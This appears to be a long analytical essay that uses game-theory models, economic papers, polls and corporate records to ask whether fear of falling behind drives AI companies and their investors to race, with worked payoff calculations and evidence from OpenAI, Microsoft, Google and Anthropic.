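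But Pew asked about both chatbot use and the speed of AI development in the same February survey, and only 21% of adults said that AI was advancing at about the right pace or too slowly. Even if all of them used chatbots, they would make up 43% of users, so at least 57% of users thought AI was advancing too quickly or weren't sure.

Young people show the same split. Gallup (2026) reports that Gen Z adults have become more negative about AI even as they adopt it. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) finds that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves.

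The defender's best reply is that customers' payments fund the next model whether they like it or not, so anyone who seriously objected would cancel. But one person who cancels loses a useful tool and has almost no effect on the speed of AI. An AI user can consistently keep a subscription and vote for a common rule, just as a fisherman can keep fishing while he asks for a quota that binds every boat. Customers also can't consent for anyone else. In Quinnipiac's poll, 27% of Americans volunteered that they had never used AI tools, and they face the same danger as users.

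## Working out what kind of contest the developers are in

A company that calls for slower AI development while training stronger models may fear falling behind, want the rewards of winning, or both. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to measure the two motives separately.

### Measuring fear and greed

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the two motives by comparing payoffs:

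greed = (racing alone) − (both slowing)

fear = (both racing) − (slowing alone)

Greed is what a company gains by taking advantage of a rival that has slowed down, and fear is what it loses by slowing down while its rival races.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company might get 3 if both slow and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Greed, the gain from racing when the rival slows, is 5 − 3 = 2. Fear, the loss avoided by racing when the rival races, is 1 − 0 = 1. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 each instead of 3.

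In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose each company gets 4 if both slow and 2 if both race, while a company that races alone gets 3 and one that slows alone gets 0. Fear is now 2, but greed is −1. Each company does best by copying its rival, so both slowing and both racing are equilibria. *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society* (2008) points out that the players may miss the better equilibrium only because each fears what the other will do.

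Assurance can solve a stag hunt. If a company thinks its rival will slow with probability q, slowing is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Slowing is better when q is above 2/3. In general, the company needs

q > fear/(fear − greed)

which matches a formula in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015). Inspections or a good track record could provide that much confidence, and nobody would have to punish anyone.

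In the prisoner's dilemma, a company gains 2 by racing even if it is certain its rival will slow, so trust alone can't prevent a race. Changing the payoffs can, for example with a penalty of more than 2 for racing. Repeating the game can also help. If each company threatens to race forever once the other has raced, a company that breaks the truce gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Keeping the truce is at least as good if the chance of another round is always 50% or more. But the threat doesn't work if a company can win for good by racing for one round.

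Fear therefore fully explains a race only when greed is zero or negative. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company can truthfully say that it fears its rival and still cheat on a truce.

### How danger changes the game

None of these payoffs includes the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the companies in the prisoner's dilemma have a 50% chance of surviving if one of them races and a 25% chance if both do, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 2.5 instead of 5, and racing together is worth 0.25 instead of 1.

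| Game | Both slow | Race alone | Slow alone | Both race | Greed | Fear | Confidence needed to slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No amount is enough |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 | Above 67% |
| Prisoner's dilemma with danger | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 | Above 33% |

The danger of racing has turned the contest from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A company no longer gains by racing if its rival slows, though it still does slightly worse by slowing if its rival races. Slowing is therefore worthwhile if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the rival will slow too.

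This takes a large risk, however, because greed stays positive until the risk from one company racing reaches 40%. If the risk were 10% with one company racing and 20% with both, greed would be 1.5 and fear 0.8, which is still a prisoner's dilemma. The size of the prize matters as much as the risk. If racing alone were worth only 3.5 before allowing for risk, a risk of about 14% would remove the greed.

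The result also depends on what happens to a company that slows alone. If it kept a business worth 1 instead of 0, its expected payoff would be 0.5 after allowing for danger, twice what it would get by racing. Fear would then be negative too, and each company would do better to slow whatever the other did.

Real companies also disagree about the danger. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) applies the same tests to games in which the players' payoffs differ. Suppose one company believes the higher risks in the table and its rival believes the risks are 10% and 20%. The more worried company would slow down if its rival did, but the rival would race whatever the other company did, so both race. Assurance can't help, because the rival can't honestly promise to slow down.

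In the preliminary paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and that it is harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons were. Dasdan also doubts that repeated play will help, because that requires patient players who can see what the others are doing and don't expect a final round. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay, takes the opposite side and has sliders for readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. The sliders are a sensible approach, since racing is the better choice whatever the rival does at some levels of risk but not at others. Dasdan's point about seeing what rivals do is a stronger objection, because it applies even in a stag hunt, where each company would slow down if the others did but needs to know whether they have.

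### More rivals and closer races

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early model of how competition reduces safety. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams (EA Forum, *AI race*). If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

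Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which isn't worthwhile if losing to a careful leader pays at least as well:

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) · s

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If e falls to 0.5, the risk falls to 40%.

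Adding teams usually shrinks the lead. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. With complete enmity between the teams, the average risk rises from 67% to 83%.

Anything that makes losing less painful reduces the danger in this model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model to study a promise by developers to share extreme profits, which works like a lower e. A bigger lead also helps. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that a large enough subsidy to one developer can produce very high safety, because that developer can be careful and still win. Cheaper computing power for everyone can reduce safety if more capable systems are much harder to make safe.

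Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams take more risks when they know their own capability, or everyone's, than when they know nothing. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result, because teams that learn they are far apart may compete less, while teams that learn they are close may cut corners. In the formula above, with complete enmity, the risk is 40% when the lead is 0.6 and 95% when it is 0.05. Since the leading AI companies are close together, news about each other's capability is more likely to speed them up than to slow them down.

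The model's main limitation is that each team chooses its safety level once and the first AI ends the race. *To regulate or not* (2019) divides the race into many rounds. A company that follows safety procedures in a round gives up some of its payoff and moves more slowly, while a company that ignores them becomes more likely to suffer a setback. But the setback affects only the company that took the risk, so this model fits product failures better than a catastrophe that harms everyone. Laboratory experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) study how people behave in races of this kind.

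### Racing towards something nobody wants

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. They find that as the number of companies grows, each spends a larger share on speed, and the chance of doom rises. Beyond a certain number, the companies keep racing even though they would be better off, on average, if nobody reached AGI.

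Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that companies race in these circumstances "because other firms are racing". A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves every company with a payoff of −8, and otherwise the winner gets 10 and the loser gets 0. A company that races alone can expect 0.4 · 10 − 0.6 · 8 = −0.8, and its rival can expect −4.8. If both race with equal odds of winning, each can expect −2.8. If neither races, both get 0. Greed, the gain from racing when the rival stops, is −0.8, and fear, the loss from stopping when the rival races, is 2. This is therefore a stag hunt in which each company would stop if it were more than 71% confident that the other would.

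In the model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the chance of doom when few companies are racing, because they spend more on safety too, but raises it when there are many. A company can also slow its rivals by credibly committing to be more careful itself.

We can't tell from the model how many companies are too many in the real world. Each company in the model also makes just one decision and cannot respond to what the others do.

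### When competition causes early release

Companies can also rush the release of a finished product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a Toulouse School of Economics paper, models two companies, each with an AI system that may be unsafe. Each can release its system now or test it privately and decide later. Whichever releases first gets a larger share of the market, and the public soon learns whether its system is safe.

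If private tests are perfect and an immediate release would lose money on average, the two companies would earn more in total by waiting. Competition can still make both release early because each wants the larger market share. Early release is more likely when being first is worth more. It is also more likely when the two systems are similar, because if one is safe, the other probably is too, and there is then a profitable market to win.

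Choi and colleagues distinguish two versions of this race. In the first, early release is the only equilibrium and greed is positive, meaning a company would release early even if it knew its rival would wait. In the second, both companies waiting is also an equilibrium, and they release early only because each expects the other to. They call the second version, which has the structure of a stag hunt, a "FOMO-driven race to the bottom" (FOMO stands for fear of missing out).

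Competition can also make companies too slow. If private tests are poor and the companies' systems are very similar, each company may wait for its rival to take the risk of finding out whether the systems are safe. In the model, as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, companies go from releasing early to releasing too little, and when the risk is high enough, nobody releases early.

The paper also shows that a single company with no rivals would release at the right time for society if it paid for the same share of the harm as it receives of the total gains, counting both its profits and consumers' gains. If consumers gain three dollars for every dollar of profit, for example, the company should pay for a quarter of the harm. Making it pay for all the harm would make it too cautious, a problem Bostrom and his co-authors also raised in their discussion of risk externalities.

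These results apply to mistakes that a company can undo. In the model, the company can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period and prevent further harm, which would be impossible after human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

### When pacing together pays more than racing

Companies can watch each other and change speed as they go, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two that do. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the companies' top speed. There is no danger while both companies' capability stays within what safety research can handle, but once the leader goes beyond that level, a disaster can end the profits of both.

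When a company advances at full speed, its own profits grow at rate α and its rival's shrink at rate β. If both race, profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety research, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no danger. With a discount rate of r and a constant hazard of λ beyond the safe level, the value of each path, for every dollar of current profit, is

pacing together = 1/(r − g(α − β))

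racing together = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing together therefore pays more when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that both companies get by racing.

If α is 60% a year, β is 40% and safety research advances at half of full speed, there are three ranges of hazard.

- Below 10% a year, racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. Both companies earn more by racing together, so neither wants a truce.
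- From 10% to 30%, both pacing and racing are equilibria. Pacing pays more, but a company that expects its rival to race should race too.
- Above 30%, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Even if its rival never slowed down, a leader would gain by staying at the safe level for a while.

The upper limit is (1 − g)α. If the hazard grows as the leader moves further beyond the safe level, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

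In the lowest range, the companies aren't trapped by fear, because they would choose to race even if they could make a binding agreement. Their choice may still be terrible for everyone else, since the model counts only their profits. The middle range is a stag hunt, and a small loss can be enough to keep the race going. In one example from the paper, a leader whose rival never slows down earns only about 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing.

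Faster safety research makes pacing easier, partly because a company that keeps pace with it gives up less growth. If safety research advanced at 80% of full speed, the limits in the example would fall to 4% and 12%. But pacing may not be worthwhile if the companies are already far beyond the safe level, because they would face danger during a long wait.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If rivals see a new model only when it is released, a company can race in secret and build a lead before they respond. In the example, with a discount rate of 30% and a hazard of 12%, pacing works only if models stay hidden for no more than about six months. With a hazard of 20%, the limit rises to about 2.9 years. If models stay hidden for longer than the limit, both companies would prefer pacing but couldn't trust each other to do it, much as in a prisoner's dilemma.

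In *Racing to the precipice*, teams become more reckless when they know more about each other, because they choose only once and can use the information only to compete. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can also use it to catch a cheater and respond. Companies that want pacing therefore need to show each other what they are building now, and outside evaluators working inside each company could help them do that.

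The model has only two companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China. It includes state hazard but not step hazard, and safety research advances at the same rate whatever the companies do. In the middle range, the model doesn't predict which equilibrium the companies will reach.

### Separating the prize from the shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses a model of three companies to try to work out how much of the hurry comes from competition for the prize and how much from each company bearing only part of the danger. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. More research helps a company finish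 sooner, and each month's head start improves its odds of winning the prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

| Situation | Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
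| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule is the single research share that would give the companies the most total value. It nearly stops capability research, but the takeoff still finishes within six years because the companies' computing power keeps doubling every six months.

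A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard over the takeoff by about 0.083. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of that, and another 0.005 comes from the company counting only a third of the danger it creates. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize. Under a rule common to all the companies, the required reduction falls to 0.0025.

How much of the race the contest explains depends on which of the two forces we remove first, because they multiply each other. If we remove the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If we first make each company count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest explains only the remaining 39% of the improvement. The average is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's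 share is 69% if we remove it first, 20% if we remove it second, and 44% on average, so on average it no longer explains most of the race.

The contest can drive a company by greed, because it rewards getting ahead, and by fear, because it rewards not falling behind. The model's payoffs can separate the two motives. In the 75% case, if each company can choose only the racing share or the common rule's share, and its payoff when all three slow down is set at 100, then it gets about 141 by racing alone, 30 when all three race, and 21 by slowing alone. Greed is the gain from racing when the other two slow down, about 41, and fear is the gain from racing when the other two race, which is 9. On these numbers, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and greed is the stronger motive even though racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.

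The kind of contest depends heavily on the size of the prize, which Gan assumes is half of what the companies stand to win. If it were a quarter, greed would fall to 7 and fear to about −1. The contest would then be a game of chicken, in which a company wants to race only if the others don't.

One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one company slows to a research share of 0.06%, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve. A small slowdown by one company might not slow the others at all. Rivals slow in response when the prize is large compared with what each company keeps if it loses, and speed up when the prize is small. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are therefore more hopeful about one company's example than Gan's model justifies.

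Perhaps Gan's most surprising result is that complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each company would bear the full danger of its own research because that research would advance everyone's AI, so all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But real open-source releases come late, leave out private research and help foreign rivals. The model also covers only the danger from misaligned AI, not the harm that criminals or terrorists could do with published findings. The result therefore gives good reason to think that secrecy intensifies the race, though it is weak support for publishing everything.

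The numbers deserve much less trust than the mechanism. Gan takes the 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which based the timing and the risk on judgement. Gan assumes the size of the prize and the 50% research share, then sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies choose that share. This builds in much of the finding that the contest matters. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, or the risk is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, leads the companies to choose 50%.

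Gan also leaves out consumers' gains from earlier AI and everyone else's losses from a catastrophe, so 69 months is the best delay for the companies, and the best delay for society could be longer or shorter. Deaths during the delay would not by themselves justify a faster rule. About 0.06% of people die each month, while the common rule stops adding delay once another month would improve the chance of survival by less than about 0.25%, so someone who counted only the lives of people alive today would wait even longer. A faster rule would have to be justified by other gains, such as higher incomes or better health for the living, or by a lower estimate of the danger.

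## Testing whether fear drives the companies and their investors

Game theory shows how fear of falling behind could produce a race, but it can't show whether fear drives the real companies. Other motives could make them hurry just as much. A company may expect a large profit whatever its rivals do. Its leaders may believe that AI will do so much good that even a month's delay matters. Its researchers may want to solve a great scientific problem, and its founders may be convinced that powerful AI is safest in their own hands.

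These motives should lead to different behaviour in at least some situations.

| Motive | After a rival's release | When ahead | When offered a limit that binds everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of falling behind | Speeds up | Eases off | Accepts, if it trusts that rivals will comply |
| Expected profit | Speeds up if being late would cost it sales | Keeps going while progress pays | Accepts only if the limit protects its profits |
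| Belief in the benefits | Changes little, since the benefits arrive anyway | Keeps going | Refuses, unless it thinks the danger outweighs the delay |
| Scientific ambition | Hurries to avoid coming second, or picks another problem | Keeps going | Resists limits on research more than limits on sales |
| Conviction that it is the safest pair of hands | Speeds up if the rival seems careless | Spends some of the lead on caution but tries to keep it | Accepts, if the limit doesn't put a careless rival in front |

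Reactions to a rival's release are the easiest evidence to observe but the weakest, because almost any motive can make a company speed up. A company's behavior when it is ahead is more useful, because a frightened company can relax once it has a lead, while one that wants profits or discoveries has no such reason to slow down. The best test is a binding limit on all competitors, because it removes the fear of falling behind and leaves the other motives in place.

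Fear is hardest to distinguish from a company's belief that it would handle the technology more safely than anyone else. A company acting only from fear should accept a rule that halts everyone's progress, even if a rival is slightly ahead, whereas a company that trusts nobody else with the technology should reject it.

### Why stated motives are weak evidence

Executives would often say in public that "we have to hurry because they are hurrying" whether or not it was true. The explanation blames someone else for the hurry, sounds better than "we want the money", and may persuade a government to help.

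Private messages are better evidence, but people also write them to persuade. An executive asking his boss for a billion dollars has good reason to make the competition sound frightening. The messages that become public are also a biased sample. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, points out that the latest exhibits were a partial record selected to support his case.

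People may not know their own motives either, and people within one company may have different motives. An article from Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, describes a senior employee at an AI start-up who thought there was a 50% chance that AI would end life as we know it. When someone asked how he could keep building it, he mentioned his nice house and car. The article also suggests that researchers dread pausing because a competitor might make the discovery first. Scientific ambition therefore includes its own fear of falling behind, since the second person to discover something gets little credit.

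The most useful evidence is conduct that cost a company something, followed by admissions that embarrassed the person who made them.

### The founding of OpenAI

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI that would support all regulation. Some sort of nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would be paid like those at a successful start-up. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message.

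Altman was worried about who would develop AI first, which is much closer to the conviction that some developers are safer than others. This wasn't fear of falling behind in the ordinary sense, because he had no AI developer of his own that could fall behind. He also doesn't consider in the email that, even if nobody could stop AI, a second large project could make it arrive sooner and give Google a reason to hurry.

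Musk gave a similar account at the trial in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he told the court that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk had concluded that Page wasn't taking the risks seriously. He also recalled that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, with nothing to counterbalance it, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

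Within two years, the founders distrusted each other in the same way. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might create one, but they thought the proposed company structure would allow Musk to do it instead. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their own decisions.

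That confession deserves more weight than most of the testimony because it made the people who wrote it look bad, and they had no lawsuit to win at the time. A line in Brockman's private journal from the same year supports it: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that his stake is now worth almost $30 billion. He could have wanted both the money and a good outcome for the world, and the email suggests that he did.

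Altman testified that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). OpenAI argued that Musk sued because he couldn't get control for himself. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had filed too late. The verdict therefore doesn't show whose account of the motives was right.

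Rivals did affect how much money OpenAI said it had. Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them to announce $1 billion so that they wouldn't sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Fortune (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. A rival that believed the announcement would have overestimated OpenAI's donations several times over. This is one way a herd can form, since companies respond to each other's announcements, which are partly meant to impress.

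### Microsoft's change of mind

Microsoft is the investor whose private reasoning we know best. When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked his team whether anyone had asked Microsoft to participate. The donors included Amazon's cloud business but not Microsoft.

For years, Microsoft refused to spend much in response to this apparent fear of missing out. In August 2017, OpenAI asked for a huge increase in computing power to train an AI to play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives decided that they would lose too much money, and OpenAI took the project to Google. In January 2018, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, warned that OpenAI might leave for Amazon and speak badly of Microsoft, but he wasn't sure that OpenAI's goodwill was worth the cost.

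In June 2019, Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates in an email that he had been wrong to dismiss his rivals' AI work (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). He became "very, very worried" when he looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models. Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning and had needed about six months to train one model because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief, Amy Hood, to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $1 billion deal the following month.

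The timing is good evidence that fear played a part in Microsoft's investment. Microsoft had known about OpenAI for years, and it invested soon after its leaders learned how far behind Google they were. But OpenAI was also offering more by then. Its earlier requests had mostly been for cheap computers, while the 2019 deal gave Microsoft exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a licence to sell its technology. Hood expected most of the money to come from cloud revenue. Gates had read the same alarming email but wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, so fear gave Microsoft a reason to act but doesn't explain why it chose to invest in OpenAI.

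Three years later, Nadella feared Microsoft's own partner, OpenAI. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, he wrote in an email that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM's early partnership with Microsoft on personal computers had helped make Microsoft the more powerful company. Musk's lawyer paired the email with a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which GeekWire says projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion.

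Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. If those were the only two outcomes, the investment would break even at a 14% chance of success, ignoring the years of waiting. An investor with no fear would have taken the deal if he thought success was much more likely than that. The IBM email shows that Nadella was afraid, but the memo suggests that Microsoft might have invested without that fear.

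Investors can also push the companies they fund to hurry. In 2022, people at OpenAI most often cited a goal of $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed to reach it to justify the next investment. A researcher working towards that target had to hurry whether Microsoft was motivated by fear or greed.

### The two code reds

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and within weeks Google was alarmed. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) relays a New York Times report that the company saw such tools as a "code red" threat to its search business. Google's executives were publicly cautious about introducing new AI features, but the company greatly expanded its efforts to catch up. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said the phrase "code red" wasn't his, though Fortune (2023)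 notes that he didn't deny someone had used it. A few months later, Google learned that Samsung might replace it with Microsoft's Bing as the search engine on its phones, ending a contract worth $3 billion a year.

This is the clearest case of fear among the companies. Google had a very profitable business and could be careful until a rival threatened it. Belief in the benefits doesn't explain the timing, because ChatGPT was already providing whatever benefits a chatbot has. But the fear was rational, since Google could lose a lot of money.

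Fortune (2025) reports that three years later, on 1 December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI as Google made a comeback with Gemini 3. He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to delay other work. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) lists advertising and autonomous agents among the delayed projects.

Desire for quick profit is a poor explanation, because a company that wanted money as soon as possible would not have put off advertising. Desire for later profit is a better one, because users who leave for Gemini won't see advertisements in ChatGPT. The company also moved people from one kind of AI work to another, intending to improve ChatGPT sooner and agents later, so the memo is weak evidence that competition speeds up everything a frontier developer does.

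### Safety policies that depend on rivals

A company's safety policy can show how it expects to behave if a competitor is less careful. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the rival.

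Anthropic went further in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

A company acting from fear should behave almost exactly this way, stopping when it's safely ahead and continuing when someone is close behind. The behavior also fits a company that considers itself the safest developer and thinks a pause would give the lead to a worse one. But a company that cared only about profit would want an escape clause too, because pausing is expensive and the clause provides a respectable reason not to do it. The wording is therefore consistent with all three motives. How a company acts when it has a large lead could help distinguish them, and Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model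 for several months in 2026 is modest evidence against pure profit-seeking.

A policy of relaxing safeguards when rivals relax theirs would be more convincing if the company also committed to tightening them again when rivals do. The company should also let someone else check its claim that a rival has become careless. Otherwise, two companies with such policies can take turns loosening them, each citing the other's last change, until neither policy requires much.

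### Spending, revenue and the fear of spending too little

Pichai told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of investing too little was higher.

Such statements sound like fear, but they can also describe an ordinary bet. Suppose a company will lose L if it builds data centres that nobody needs, and will miss out on M if AI succeeds and it hasn't built them. If p is the chance that AI succeeds, the company should build when

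p · M > (1 − p) · L

which means that p has to be above L/(L + M). If L is $200 billion and M is $1 trillion, a 17% chance of success is enough.

The role of fear depends on where M comes from. Suppose a company that built later could still get half of the trillion, provided its rivals also waited. If they did wait, building now would protect only $500 billion, and p would have to be above 29% to justify it. An executive who puts the chance of success at 20% is therefore building because of rivals. One who puts it at 50% would build anyway, so fear of falling behind doesn't change the decision. Executives rarely publish their p, so we can't tell from their statements which case applies.

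Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% in a year. In August, press reports put annualised revenue at more than $40 billion for OpenAI and more than $65 billion for Anthropic. At the end of September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's figure at about $70 billion. Even with that higher figure, the two developers' combined annualised revenue was less than a fifth of the four companies' planned capital spending.

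The comparison is rough because the four giants also earn money from AI in other ways, and data centres last for years. The growth in revenue matters more than the comparison. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, so it at least doubled in eight months. Only fear, faith or a very long view could explain heavy spending on AI when it earned almost nothing, but with revenue growing this fast, expected profit can explain much more of the spending.

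But some of that revenue may come from fear. IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 2025, and 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. The executives also said only about a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the return they expected. IBM sells AI services, and the question about falling behind wasn't limited to AI. Still, if customers buy AI partly because their competitors do, a developer motivated only by profit can depend on its customers' fear. Its revenue could then fall quickly if customers decided they had just been copying each other.

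The economist Raghuram Rajan, writing in Mint, expects the pressure to spread from AI developers to other businesses. He writes that developers have put so much computing power into training that they need more revenue soon. Anthropic has therefore launched a joint venture, Ode, which places its engineers inside other businesses to help them use AI. Once some banks have much better chatbots, Rajan says, all banks will be under pressure to follow.

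### How real is the prize?

Much of the hurry rests on the belief that the first company with a fully self-improving AI will stay ahead permanently. Rajan doubts this. He thinks the leader might lead by a month or two before others catch up, since rivals can find new techniques and hire each other's staff.

The record so far supports him. According to Musk, Google had everything in 2015. Google panicked over OpenAI's chatbot in 2022, and OpenAI panicked over Google's model three years later. By November 2026, OpenAI was claiming a lead over Anthropic on professional work. Each of these companies has been behind at some point, and none has had to leave the race as a result. The fear of being shut out forever therefore looks exaggerated, although catching up can be very expensive.

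But a series of temporary leads can't rule out a small chance of a permanent one. Suppose the lead has changed hands ten times. If each new leader had a 20% chance of staying ahead for good, the chance of seeing no permanent winner would be only 11%, so the record would be decent evidence against a figure that high. If each had a 1% chance, we would see no permanent winner 90% of the time, so the record would be almost no evidence against a chance that small.

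A 1% chance of a permanent lead could still be worth more than all the other benefits of being first. If a leader earns an extra $10 billion a month, a two-month lead is worth $20 billion. If a permanent lead is worth $5 trillion, a 1% chance of one is worth $50 billion. Most of the value in this example comes from a probability that nobody can measure, so fear and wishful thinking can easily influence the estimate. Past leads came while humans did most of the research, so someone who expects AI to take over that work can reasonably say that the next lead will be different. But Rajan's point about hiring and copying would still apply unless the leader kept its methods secret.

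A lead in customers may last longer than a lead in capability. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and OpenAI kept a very large business even after Google's models caught up. A company can therefore be right to fear a rival's popular product but still overestimate the importance of having the best model in any given month.

Rajan suggests another motive that doesn't depend on the size of the commercial prize. He thinks the leaders of the top AI companies don't trust one another with the power that advanced AI would bring, and that each believes only he can handle it well. Better information about market shares wouldn't change such a leader's mind.

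### A race between strangers

Experiments can avoid some of these problems, because researchers observe the choices directly and know what the players stand to gain. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han paired people recruited online and asked them to play rival technology companies. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half.

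An unsafe choice earned 2.4 points if the rival was safe and 2 if the rival was unsafe. A safe choice earned 1 or 0.6 points, respectively. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it took nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the players split the prize if they tied. But a winner who had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had always been unsafe, and half that for a player who had been unsafe half the time.

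The expected points in a nine-round game, for players who never change their choice, work out as follows.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

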